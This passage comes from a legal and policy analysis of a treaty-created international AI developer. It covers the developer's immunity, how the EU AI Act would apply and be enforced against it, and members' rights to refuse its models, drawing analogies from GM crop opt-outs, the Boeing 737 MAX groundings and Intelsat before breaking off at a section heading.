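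A carefully drafted waiver for commercial activity would be the most direct way to limit the developer's immunity. The founding agreement of the International Finance Corporation (IFC) allows lawsuits in the courts of countries where it has an office. American judges read that permission narrowly in the Gujarat case, reasoning that the IFC had meant to accept only lawsuits that would help it do business, such as claims by its lenders. The agreement also bars claims by member states and anyone acting for them, so an AI treaty that copied this wording would prevent every member's regulators from suing. A better clause would expressly cover regulators, apply to fines as well as private claims, and allow courts to collect from the developer's sales income.

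Letting the developer decide case by case whether to waive its immunity would be a much weaker safeguard. The president of the European Patent Office must waive immunity when it obstructs justice and waiving it would not harm the organisation's interests, but the president decides whether those conditions hold. The European Space Agency's council had a similar duty when the two programmers sued, but the agency still pleaded immunity.

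The treaty could also include a wider version of ITER's clause on French law, and require the developer to give regulators the records they need. Consumer law would then clearly apply to the developer, but a regulator still could not ask a court to enforce it without a waiver of immunity. The government would have to complain to the developer's council or use any procedure the treaty provided for disputes between the developer and its members.

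Compulsory insurance would help patients more than it would help regulators. EU countries already require drivers to have insurance, and let injured people claim directly from the insurer. An AI treaty could adopt the same rule. A private insurer has no immunity, so a patient could sue it in a local court even if the developer's accounts remained immune. The insurer might also demand tests before it covered a model. But many countries do not allow insurance against regulatory fines. One fault in a widely used model could also injure people in dozens of countries at once, so private insurers would probably cap their cover, and member governments would have to pay for losses above the cap.

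A claims tribunal could hear both kinds of case, but only if the treaty itself created it. A promise to set one up later is not enough, as Haiti's experience with the UN shows. After peacekeepers brought cholera to the country in 2010, victims asked the UN for compensation. The UN refused to consider their claims, saying that this would involve reviewing political and policy matters. American courts then upheld the UN's immunity, even though the 1946 treaty required it to provide ways of settling private-law disputes and it had offered the victims none.

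The AI treaty should therefore name the tribunal, open it to patients and regulators, and make its decisions binding. A consumer authority could set its €2 million fine under national law, and the developer could appeal the fine to the tribunal instead of ignoring it. The developer would pay from a reserve that its council could not reduce. Judges would need access to secret test results, perhaps through a few cleared experts, because the developer could otherwise defeat a claim by withholding evidence.

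A good tribunal would also strengthen the developer's immunity in national courts. Under *Waite and Kennedy*, a national court has less reason to hear a patient's claim when the patient can get a fair hearing somewhere else. Governments that wanted their own courts to keep hearing claims over ordinary sales would have to write that into the treaty too.

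## How the EU AI Act would apply

The EU AI Act would probably apply to the developer's models once they reached the European market, even if immunity stopped the European Commission from collecting a fine. But it would be of limited help to the health ministry, because only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models. National authorities deal mainly with the tools that companies build on those models and the hospitals and banks that use those tools.

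*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed some duties and gave the Commission a larger share of supervision, so older summaries of the Act can be misleading.

### Whether the Act covers the developer

Under the amended text in *Article 2 Scope*, any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must comply with the Act, wherever the provider is established. The Act would therefore still apply if the facility were built in Switzerland or Canada. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the definition of a provider, which includes companies, public authorities, agencies and other bodies, whether or not they charge. It also includes a body that has someone else develop a model and markets it under its own name. The organisation in MacAskill's draft treaty would therefore be a provider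 even though it hired companies to build its models.

The Act would also apply to a model built jointly by a consortium. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models, the provider would usually be the consortium's coordinator, though it might be the consortium itself, depending on the facts.

One of the Act's exceptions supports the reading that it can cover international organisations. The Act does not apply to "international organisations falling within the scope of this Regulation" when they use AI under agreements on law enforcement or judicial cooperation with the EU or its member states, provided that they protect fundamental rights adequately. Legislators would not have needed that exception if the Act already excluded all international organisations, and the quoted phrase implies that it covers some.

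The developer's lawyers could reply that the legislators did not have such an organisation in mind when they wrote the exception. It covers bodies that use AI when they work with European police and courts, as Interpol might. It does not mention organisations that build and release models, and no treaty-created AI developer existed when the EU adopted the Act in 2024. The lawyers could argue that the EU should not regulate a body that its member states helped found unless the Act clearly provides for it.

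The legislators probably did not have an international developer in mind, but the AI Act's definition of a provider is broad enough to cover one. The CJEU read consumer law in a similarly broad way when it held that a German public insurer could be a trader. Exempting the developer would also leave the most capable models subject to fewer rules than a start-up's models. The AI Act's wording on international organisations is clearer than the GDPR's.

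The developer would have a better argument that it had not placed its model on the market if it sold nothing. A provider places a model on the market only when it supplies the model in the course of a commercial activity, even if nobody pays. Sending copies only to member governments for their own use, as the treaty required, might not count as commercial activity, but licensing the same model to software companies would. The rules for complete AI systems, such as a finished chatbot, are harder to avoid, because they also apply when a provider supplies a system directly to its first user.

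The Act also excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army and a hospital used the same model, the Act would still apply to the hospital's system. The Act does not cover models used only for scientific research, or research and testing done before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Most of the developer's work inside its facility would therefore fall outside the Act until release. EU rules on consumer protection, product safety and personal data still apply alongside the Act.

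### The developer's duties

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets out what every provider of a general-purpose model must do. The provider must keep technical documentation, including test results, ready for the AI Office and national authorities. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training.

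The information that the developer would have to give other companies would help the health ministry most. A company that wanted to build an emergency triage tool could ask whether anyone had tested the model on notes in the national language. If no one had, the documentation should disclose that limitation. But the developer could withhold trade secrets, and none of these duties would require it to test the model in every language.

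Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced capabilities could do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, according to *Article 51*. For everyone except the international developer, MAGIC would limit training to a tenth of that figure, and MacAskill's draft would limit it to a hundred times that figure. The presumption would therefore cover every model that only the developer could build under MacAskill's limit, but it would miss the smallest of those reserved for the developer under MAGIC's, although the Commission can designate a model individually.

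The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the threshold as under review. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that it dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Raising it would make little difference to the developer, because the underlying legal test is whether a model is as capable as the most advanced ones, and only the developer could lawfully build those.

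Article 55 of the Act, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to reduce the systemic risks it finds. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against attack. That protection should be easy to provide in a facility as isolated as the one MAGIC proposes. Publishing the weights would not exempt the developer from these duties. The Act excuses providers of free, open models from some documentation, but not if the models pose systemic risk.

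A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass the computing threshold, even if the model has not been released.

The duties on systemic risk would give the ministry little help, because a model that misread clinical notes in one small country could injure many patients there without endangering the EU as a whole.

A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it before placing a model on the market, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* explains. The representative must keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years and answer the AI Office's questions. This could matter a great deal if the developer had immunity, because the representative would normally be an ordinary firm without immunity. The developer might claim that the copy was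 part of its protected archives, but it would have handed the copy over so that regulators could see it.

A developer headquartered in an EU country would not need a representative, so the Commission might have more trouble getting documents from a developer in France than from one in Switzerland.

### From questions to a recall

The European Commission has enforced the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The AI Office handles enforcement and prefers to start with technical discussions in which providers explain how they assess and reduce risks. The Commission expects these discussions to continue now that it has formal powers.

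If discussions are not enough, the Commission can request the provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Under *Article 91*, if the provider has no legal personality, the people authorised to represent it must reply. Governments therefore could not avoid these requests by running the developer as a joint project without forming a legal entity.

The AI Office can also test a model itself when the documents leave compliance in doubt, or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the board that represents EU countries. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an online interface, or to its source code. Detailed rules for these evaluations entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing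 Act*. If the developer kept its hardware off the internet, the experts would probably have to work inside its facility.

Article 93 of the AI Act contains the European Commission's strongest measures. The Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding.

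Under the Act, these measures are requests, though lawyers often call them orders. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it but cannot switch the model off. For most companies, the difference between a request and an order hardly matters, because they want to keep selling in the EU and have money there that authorities can seize. But an immune developer could refuse both to comply and to pay the fine.

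### What counts as turnover

The maximum fine for breaking the rules on models is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* does not explain what turnover means for an organisation that depends mainly on government contributions. In EU merger law, turnover is income from selling goods and services. If the Commission used that meaning here, it could not count government contributions.

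Suppose the developer received €20 billion a year from its members and €200 million in licence fees. If only the fees counted as turnover, 3 per cent of turnover would be €6 million, so the €15 million limit would apply, and the largest possible fine would be less than a thousandth of the developer's income. The percentage would set the limit only once annual sales passed €500 million. If members' contributions also counted as turnover, the limit would be €606 million.

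The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase these fines, so it would probably settle the question. The July amendments use a broader phrase, but only for daily penalties concerning AI systems, which can reach 5% of "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover". A government's contribution is more naturally income than turnover. A treaty could remove the doubt by naming the accounts used to calculate a fine.

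### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia reportedly received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The requests came after hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

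Asked by a journalist on 11 September about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

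The Commission is evidently willing to use the Act against foreign companies with very capable models. But a company can answer questions without giving up anything important, so these steps are weak evidence of what would happen if a provider refused a recall. The international developer would also be a more awkward target than OpenAI, because the Commission might have to investigate a model that EU governments, or the EU itself, had voted to release.

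### Who supervises what

Under Article 88, only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. A national authority can ask the Commission to use its powers when this would help the authority do its own work, but no EU country can use the Act to order a model off its market.

Which regulator is responsible for an AI system depends mostly on who built it. The July amendments put the AI Office in sole charge of a system when the same provider, or another company in its group, developed the underlying model. Even then, national authorities remain responsible for systems related to products under EU safety law (such as medical devices), safety components of critical infrastructure (such as the electricity supply), and systems for the administration of justice. The AI Office's sole charge also excludes certain systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions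 provide.

That last exception is narrower than it may appear, because it depends on who provides the system and not on who uses it. If a police force bought the developer's own chatbot, the AI Office would still supervise the developer. A national authority would supervise the police force as the deployer. For the developer's model, the division would look like this:

| Product or user | Supervisor under the AI Act |
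|---|---|
| The model itself | AI Office |
| The developer's own general chatbot | AI Office |
| A chatbot inside a very large search engine | AI Office |
| A medical device that the developer builds on its own model | National authority |
| A triage tool that a separate company builds on the model | National authority |
| A hospital, bank or police force using any of these | National authority |

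The AI Office has stronger powers over the AI systems it supervises than over models. The amended Act lets the Office's officials enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order access to a system. A national court may have to authorise an inspection first, and the police must help if somebody obstructs the officials. The Office can make a provider's promises binding, or find a breach, order the provider to correct it and impose fines.

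The AI Office also has the powers of a national market surveillance authority, the kind of regulator that takes unsafe toys and appliances off sale. As a last resort against a serious risk, such an authority can have internet companies block access to a website. The AI Office might therefore be able to block European users from the developer's chatbot without the developer's help, unless immunity also protected the website.

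The health ministry could not take these steps against the chatbot itself. Its country's market surveillance authority could ask the AI Office to investigate, giving the relevant facts and the rules it thought the developer had broken. The AI Office must take the request seriously, but it has up to four months to announce whether it will act, and patients could receive a lot of bad advice in that time. It may also decline to act if it gives reasons.

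The request must also go through the country's official contact point for the Act. EU countries had to designate one by August 2025, but by March 2026 the Commission's list included only eight contact points for the 27 countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). A country that had not designated one would have little basis for complaining if the AI Office ignored its request.

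### What one EU country can do

National authorities have more freedom with the triage tool, which a separate company sells. If an authority suspects that a system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, it checks whether the system complies with the Act. If it finds a breach, it tells the company to correct the fault or withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the company does too little, *Article 79* of the Act lets the authority provisionally restrict or prohibit the system in its own country.

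Other EU countries and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days when the case concerns a practice that the Act bans. If nobody objects in time, the measure stands. SpringLex's *Article 81 Union safeguard procedure* describes what follows an objection. The Commission consults the authority and the company, then decides whether the national measure was justified. If it was, the other countries must take suitable measures too; otherwise, the country that imposed the restriction must lift it.

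A company could try to avoid the strict rules by declaring that its tool is not high-risk. Article 80 allows an authority to check that classification and require the company to comply (SpringLex, *Article 80 Procedure for dealing with AI systems classified by the provider*). An authority could use this power if, for example, a company sold a triage tool as a general assistant for nurses.

Under Article 82 of the Act, an authority can require a company to remove the danger from a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers people. The company must make the correction everywhere in the EU it has sold the system. The European Commission reviews the authority's measure and may propose a different one.

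The ministry might not need that power, because the tool would probably breach the Act. A high-risk system's training and test data must take account of the setting where people will use it, as far as its purpose requires. A company that sold a triage tool to local hospitals without testing it on local patients' notes would struggle to meet that requirement. The authority could act on the missing evidence without waiting for an injury.

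If the company could not say how the developer had tested the model, the authority could ask the AI Office to obtain the information. Within 30 days, the AI Office must pass on whatever it considers relevant. This power is useful to a small country, at least when the developer cooperates.

For a tool that is also a medical device, the authority would usually follow medical device law instead. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives priority to sector procedures that offer equivalent protection. Device law allows a country to restrict a device because of a potential risk to health, and the Commission again reviews the restriction. The ministry would therefore have a similar power under a law that its medicines or devices agency would probably know better.

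Much of the AI Act's protection for hospitals does not apply yet. The July amendments postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, including emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A tool on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although one meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Until the rules apply, a ministry would depend mainly on device law, data protection law and its own purchasing decisions.

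The Act also limits the rules countries can add. Under its first recital, AI products should move freely within the EU, so countries may not restrict their sale or use unless the Act expressly authorises it. One of the few such permissions lets a country give workers more protection against their employers' use of AI. The ministry could use it to protect nurses from automated monitoring, but not to make every chatbot pass a national language test.

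### When a treaty conflicts with the Act

An AI treaty might require its members to allow every model the developer released. Whether this requirement overrode the AI Act would depend on whether the EU itself had joined the treaty.

Under Article 216(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, international agreements that the EU concludes bind its institutions and EU countries. The Court of Justice ranks such agreements above ordinary EU legislation, including the AI Act. It confirmed this in 2006 in *IATA and ELFAA*, when airlines argued that EU rules on delayed flights conflicted with an international convention. The airlines lost because the court found no conflict. Judges would likewise try to read the AI Act consistently with such an agreement before setting part of the Act aside.

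The treaty's wording would have to be precise. In *Intertanko* (2008), shipping organisations argued that an EU directive on pollution breached the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. The Court of Justice refused to test the directive against the convention because it thought the convention was not designed to give individuals rights of that kind. A general promise to give everyone access to AI would probably fail for a similar reason. A clause requiring members to admit a model within 30 days of release would have a better chance.

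Fundamental rights take precedence even over international agreements that the EU has joined. The leading case concerned Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom a United Nations committee had listed as a suspected supporter of terrorism. The EU froze his assets to carry out the UN's decision. In *Kadi* (2008), the Court of Justice annulled the EU measure as far as it concerned him, because nobody had told him the evidence against him or given him a fair chance to contest it. The court held that international obligations cannot override the EU's basic constitutional principles.

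For an AI model, this would protect some interests much better than others. A treaty that required hospitals to send patients' notes to the developer without safeguards, or left injured patients with no remedy, could be challenged. The ministry would find it harder to present its wish for local tests before use as a fundamental right, unless it could show that using the model without them put patients' lives at risk.

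Before the EU joined an AI treaty, any EU country, the European Parliament, the Council or the Commission could ask the Court of Justice whether it was compatible with the EU's founding treaties. In 2017 the court found that an agreement with Canada on airline passengers' data could not go ahead as drafted, because parts of it violated the rights to privacy and data protection. Finding a conflict at that stage would be far less disruptive than finding one after hospitals had come to rely on the developer.

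If EU countries joined without the EU, the treaty would not displace the Act. EU law protects some agreements with outside countries, broadly those that a country made before it joined the EU or, for founding members, before 1958. A new AI treaty would not qualify. The Commission could take an EU country to the Court of Justice for admitting a product that the Act prohibited, even if the treaty required the country to admit it.

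EU countries might not be free to sign such a treaty on their own. Only the EU may conclude an international agreement that could affect its common rules or alter their scope. In 2002, the Court of Justice ruled against several EU countries that had made aviation agreements with the United States, partly because the agreements affected existing EU rules. A treaty that only financed an AI laboratory might avoid this problem, but one that regulated the deployment of models would overlap with the AI Act, so the EU would have to join it or authorise its countries to do so.

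A country that signed anyway would still be bound by the treaty, because a state generally cannot use its own law as an excuse for breaking one. The United States or Japan could demand that the country admit a model while the European Commission insisted that it keep the model out.

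## A member's legal power to block or set conditions

The outcome of a dispute over a refusal would depend mostly on what the refusing member promised when it joined the AI treaty. International law leaves a state free to decide what happens in its own territory unless it has agreed otherwise. In 1927, in a case about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that limits on a state's independence cannot be presumed. A member's health ministry therefore does not need the treaty's permission to keep a model out of hospitals. Another member that objects has to identify a promise that the ministry's government has broken.

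### What silence would mean

Once a state has joined a treaty, though, it must perform its obligations in good faith under Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the treaty that governs other treaties. Under Article 27, it cannot use its own law to justify failing to do so. A government that had agreed to admit every released model could not defend a refusal by citing its hospital safety act, or even its constitution. A narrow exception covers a state that joined in obvious breach of a fundamental rule of its own law about who could commit it. The United States and France have never ratified the convention, but international courts treat these rules as customary law that binds them too.

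A treaty might instead give the developer an exclusive right to develop advanced AI and not mention deployment, as in the MAGIC proposal. Article 31 requires a treaty to be read in good faith, according to the ordinary meaning of its words in context and in light of its purpose. In ordinary speech, a hospital that uses a model is not developing it. A country that declines a product also does not undermine the treaty's purpose of preventing dangerous training.

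Even if the treaty's preamble promised to share the benefits of AI with everyone, the developer could argue only weakly that a refusal defeats this second purpose. A promise to offer a benefit does not normally oblige anyone to accept it, and a preamble is a poor basis for overriding a country's health law.

Good faith would still rule out some refusals and conditions. A member could not demand a copy of the model's weights as a condition of entry and then use them to start a rival project, because that would defeat the monopoly it had agreed to. A refusal might also breach another agreement, such as a trade treaty that forbids discrimination against foreign services. An EU country would have to comply with the AI Act, whose safeguard procedures let the Commission review national restrictions.

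A member could also lose, over time, the argument that the treaty lets it refuse a model. Under the Vienna Convention, later practice can settle what a treaty means if it shows that the parties agree. If every member admitted every model for ten years because they all believed they had to, the first to refuse would have trouble claiming that the treaty had always left it free to do so. A government could protect itself by declaring, when it joined, that it read the treaty as leaving deployment to national law.

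A member that can refuse a model can usually allow it on conditions instead, but the developer's monopoly would restrict who could meet some of them. If the ministry wanted a version trained on notes in the national language, and the treaty counted that training as development, only the developer could lawfully do it. The ministry could make retraining a condition of entry, but it would have to wait for the developer to do the work and could not hire a local company instead.

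Treaty law thus favours the ministry if the treaty has no provision on this, but the drafters can change that with one sentence. The rules for crops, aircraft and satellites show what such a sentence might look like and how governments behave under it.

### Crops approved for the whole EU

EU countries approve genetically modified crops jointly. The EU's food safety authority assesses each crop's risks to health and the environment, and once a crop is approved, a member country ordinarily cannot stop farmers from planting it. Several countries banned planting anyway, under emergency powers. The food safety authority found that the evidence did not justify the bans, but the European Commission let them stand, according to World Grain's *19 E.U. nations opt out of GM crop cultivation*.

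Italy was one of the countries that tried emergency powers, using them in 2013 to ban MON 810, an insect-resistant maize sold by Monsanto. EUbusiness reports that the authorities prosecuted a farmer, Giorgio Fidenato, for planting the maize in 2014. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that a country could not use emergency powers as a precaution when it had no evidence of a serious risk. Under a similar rule, the health ministry would need such evidence before it could use emergency powers against an AI model.

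By then the EU had created a separate opt-out. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015) lets a country ask for all or part of its territory to be excluded from a crop's approval. The company has 30 days to object. If it does not, the exclusion takes effect and the country need not give a reason.

If the company objects, the country can still ban planting, but it must give reasons, and the ban must be proportionate and must not discriminate. The directive lists seven grounds:

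- environmental policy
- town and country planning
- land use
- social and economic effects
- keeping modified material out of other products
- agricultural policy
- public policy, which a country cannot use on its own

A country's reasons for banning a crop must not conflict with the EU's environmental risk assessment. The country sends a draft of the ban to the Commission and waits 75 days, during which it must make sure nobody plants the crop. The Commission can comment but cannot veto the ban, which may last as long as the EU's approval of the crop.

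For crops already approved or awaiting approval, countries had until 3 October 2015 to ask for an exclusion. Nineteen did so for MON 810, according to *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/321* (2016). Seventeen excluded their whole territory, although Germany still allowed planting for research. Belgium excluded only Wallonia, and the United Kingdom excluded everywhere except England. Monsanto did not object to any of the requests.

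Monsanto lost little by staying silent. None of the five countries then growing modified maize opted out, according to AgroPages' *19 European countries restricted the cultivation of GE crops* (2015). An AI developer that stood to lose paying hospitals would probably object more often, so the ministry should expect to have to give reasons.

An Italian farmer also challenged the new system after the authorities fined him and ordered him to destroy his maize. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against him on 5 February 2026, according to its *Member States may under certain conditions prohibit the cultivation of genetically modified* (2026). The court gave weight to Monsanto's tacit consent and to the legislature's wide discretion over a subject with political, economic and social effects. It found no breach of the free movement of goods, because companies could still import products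 containing the maize and consumers could still buy them.

Geraci, in *The Regionalisation of the EU Single Food Market*, sees the ruling as a move away from a science-centred system, since a country no longer needs new scientific evidence to ban a crop. That is correct but incomplete. A ban that the company had opposed would have to meet the directive's stricter conditions, and the court did not have to decide how closely it would examine such a ban.

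Two features of this law would suit AI well. First, it restricts one use, planting, but leaves the product on sale, much as the ministry wants to keep a model out of hospital wards but allow it in tax offices. Second, it protects the shared assessment but leaves room for objections on grounds the assessment did not cover. If the international assessors had never tested the model on notes in the national language, the ministry could object on that ground without contradicting them. If they had tested it and found it accurate, a crop-style rule would make it much harder for the ministry to disagree.

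### The Boeing 737 MAX

Countries have much less formal freedom in aviation. Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, requires them to recognise an airworthiness certificate from the country where the aircraft is registered. The only condition is that the registering country's requirements are at least as strict as the international minimum standards.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) describes preliminary findings that in both cases a faulty sensor reading led the aircraft's software to push the nose down.

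Other authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX 8 before the FAA did. China ordered its airlines to stop flying it by 6pm on 11 March, and Ethiopia and Indonesia gave similar orders (Sito and Lee, *Aviation regulators of China, elsewhere ordered Boeing's 737 MAX 8 to stop*). That day, the FAA sent foreign authorities a notice about its safety work since the first crash.

On 12 March EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, suspended Boeing 737 MAX flights from 19:00 UTC, including those of foreign airlines flying to or from the EU. Australia and the United Kingdom also imposed bans within 48 hours of the crash. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), the FAA's acting head still saw "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". Axios' *Everything you need to know about the Boeing 737 MAX crashes* (2019) names Canada and the United States as the main holdouts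 on 12 March. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, citing new evidence from the crash.

China could ground its own airlines' 737 Max jets without anyone's permission, because a country may always act against aircraft on its own register. Banning foreign-registered aircraft is harder to justify, and FlightGlobal's *Why the Max grounding challenged principle of mutual recognition* notes that doing so appeared to contradict Article 33 of the Chicago Convention. Little remained to dispute once the FAA also grounded the Max, and apparently nobody challenged the bans in court.

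An American court had ruled on a similar ban 38 years earlier. After an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago in May 1979, the FAA grounded every American DC-10 and barred foreign ones from US airspace. European authorities agreed on a special inspection programme and restored their own aircraft's certificates from 19 June, but the FAA kept its ban until 13 July. The foreign airlines won their case against the ban in the D.C. Circuit, *British Caledonian Airways Limited v. Langhorne Bond* (1981).

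The court held that a country may question another's certificate only on the ground that the other country failed to observe the minimum standards. The FAA had never alleged this. It relied on Article 9, which lets a country close its airspace in an emergency, but the judges read that article as covering dangerous places, not dangerous types of aircraft. They recognised that accusing a foreign government of neglecting its duties is diplomatically sensitive, but said the FAA would have to make that accusation if it wanted to question the certificate on that ground.

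Under a similar recognition clause, to keep a cleared model out of hospitals, the health ministry would have to argue that the international clearing body had fallen below the treaty's own standards. This would be awkward because the ministry has no such complaint and only wants a test that nobody has done.

The events of 2019 suggest that governments will disregard a recognition duty when people have died and the certifying authority hesitates. But the ministry wants to act before anyone is hurt, when a breach would be much harder to excuse. Court review may also come too late to help either side. The D.C. Circuit, for example, ruled on the DC-10 ban about two years after it ended.

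Regulators continued to work together after the early refusals. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), experts from nine foreign aviation authorities joined a panel that reviewed how the FAA had certified the aircraft, and Brazil, Canada and the EU helped evaluate the new pilot training. The FAA lifted its grounding on 18 November 2020. EASA followed ten weeks later, and Chinese airlines did not resume commercial 737 MAX flights until January 2023.

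The FAA was also more careful about foreign aircraft this time. Its *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) cited Article 33 and the international standards as the basis for restricting foreign aircraft whose authorities did not require the new design or an equally safe alternative.

### Intelsat's earth stations

Intelsat, the model for MacAskill's draft treaty, is the closest historical match to an exclusive developer. It kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). But its privileged position was in space, and its 1971 founding treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)*, distinguishes the "space segment" (the satellites and the equipment that controls them) from everything else.

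The members owned the earth stations, whose dishes connected the satellites to each country's telephone network. Forethought lists the right to own and operate these stations among the benefits of joining the original 1964 arrangement. It also notes that the system could not work unless foreign countries built compatible stations or let someone else build them, so some degree of consent from those countries was necessary.

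Under the operating agreement that accompanied the 1971 treaty, Intelsat had to approve an earth station before it could use the satellites. The host country's designated telecommunications body submitted the application. Intelsat could therefore keep out a station that might interfere with other users, and a government that wanted no station could make sure nobody applied. Domestic law determined who could run a station and on what terms. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission licensed earth stations.

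While Intelsat was an intergovernmental body, no national authority licensed the satellites themselves. When it prepared to become a private company in 2001, it created an American subsidiary that had to apply for US licences. If AI followed the earlier arrangement, the developer would train and release its models without a national licence, while each country would decide who could connect to them and for what.

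The comparison with Intelsat has limits. An earth station was so large and expensive that a government could hardly overlook it, whereas a person can open a chatbot on a phone. Members also had few safety reasons to refuse a link that carried telephone calls. Intelsat shows that a dominant international supplier can operate while its members control the connection at home, but it is little guide to how members would settle a dispute over a harmful product.

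### Who may refuse, and who checks

| | Crop approved by the EU | Foreign aircraft with a certificate | Intelsat earth station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may refuse | National government, for all or part of its territory | National aviation authority | National government or its telecoms body |
| Grounds | None needed if the company stays silent, otherwise compelling reasons such as those listed | The registering country fell below minimum standards | Any that national law allows |
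| How long | As long as the EU approval lasts | Until the standards are met | No limit |
| Who reviews | National courts and the Court of Justice | National courts, or the ICAO council if governments bring the dispute | National courts, under national law |

The differences follow from how a refusal affects other countries. An airline needs to land in many countries on one certificate, so every refusal disrupts a shared network. A ban on planting modified maize disrupts nobody abroad, and the crop directive normally requires countries that allow planting to take steps near their borders to keep the crop from contaminating a neighbour that has banned it.

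A hospital's use of an AI model mostly affects people in one country, while a model that runs a payment system between banks in several countries affects all of those countries. A treaty could sensibly give members more freedom over the hospital's use than over the payment system.

A country's power to block or restrict medicines varies. A national regulator that refuses a WHO-prequalified medicine must give WHO its reasons, while an EU country can restrict contraceptives without making a scientific case.

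### Three clauses and one ban

Suppose a member's parliament wants to ban offering the developer's model to children under 16 as a companion, meaning a chatbot that acts as a friend or romantic partner. Schools could still use the model as a tutor. Some lawmakers think companions harm children. Others would object even if research found no harm, because they do not want software to fill that role in a child's life.

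A treaty that allowed no national refusal might contain this clause:

> Each member shall permit the deployment of every model the developer releases, from 30 days after its release. Only the council may restrict a use.

The parliament could lawfully pass the ban only if it won the vote in the council. If it lost and passed the ban anyway, domestic courts might well enforce it, since courts in many countries apply a clear statute even when it breaches a treaty. The other members could still demand that the government repeal the law and, if the breach were serious enough, suspend some of its rights under the treaty.

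The member's lawyers might cite the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, because the Vienna Convention lets interpreters consider other rules that bind the parties. That argument would be hard to win against such plain wording. The United States, the only UN member that has not ratified the children's convention, could also object that it never accepted those rules.

The clause could also apply to laws not aimed at the developer. For example, a minimum age for all companion chatbots, including those of private companies, would restrict a use of the developer's model. Drafters who wanted to keep general child protection law in force would have to exempt it explicitly.

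A clause that allowed refusal on listed grounds could borrow from the crop directive:

> A member may prohibit or restrict a use of a released model in its territory to protect children, patients or the fairness of its courts. The member must give reasons, go no further than its aim requires, and treat similar products alike. It may not contradict the clearing body's findings on a risk that body has assessed. A tribunal may annul the measure.

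Child protection is on the list, so the dispute would be about the details of the ban. The tribunal might ask why an age check or a daily time limit would not be enough. If the country let a local company sell a less capable companion to the same children, the ban would look like protectionism. The case would be hardest if the clearing body had studied children's emotional dependence on the model and found little harm. Lawmakers who relied on harm would then lose, but a moral objection would not contradict the finding, and the tribunal would have to decide whether such an objection counts as protecting children.

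The health ministry's temporary block fits this clause more easily because it names patients, would end when the local tests were done, and does not challenge any finding.

Two further details from the crop rules would help. If the developer did not object within 30 days, the country could keep the ban without giving reasons, and a developer might well decide that contesting a ban on children's companions was not worthwhile. The developer could also be required to withhold the disputed use during a waiting period, so that children did not grow attached to a companion that the country was about to remove. The waiting period would have to lapse in an emergency, such as a fault that had already injured patients.

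The loosest clause would leave the choice to each member:

> Nothing in this treaty requires a member to permit the deployment of any model. A member that prohibits or restricts one shall tell the other members within 30 days and give its reasons.

The parliament could pass its ban quickly, for either reason or both. But a government could use child safety as a pretext for blocking a model that answered teenagers' questions about the political opposition. Other members would have no claim against it under the treaty, and the only checks would be the country's own courts and any human rights treaties it had joined. Requiring the government to give reasons would at least put the pretext on record.

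These clauses only let a member be stricter than the others. None should allow a member to use a model that the clearing body has rejected as dangerous.

### Whether opt-outs would unravel the treaty

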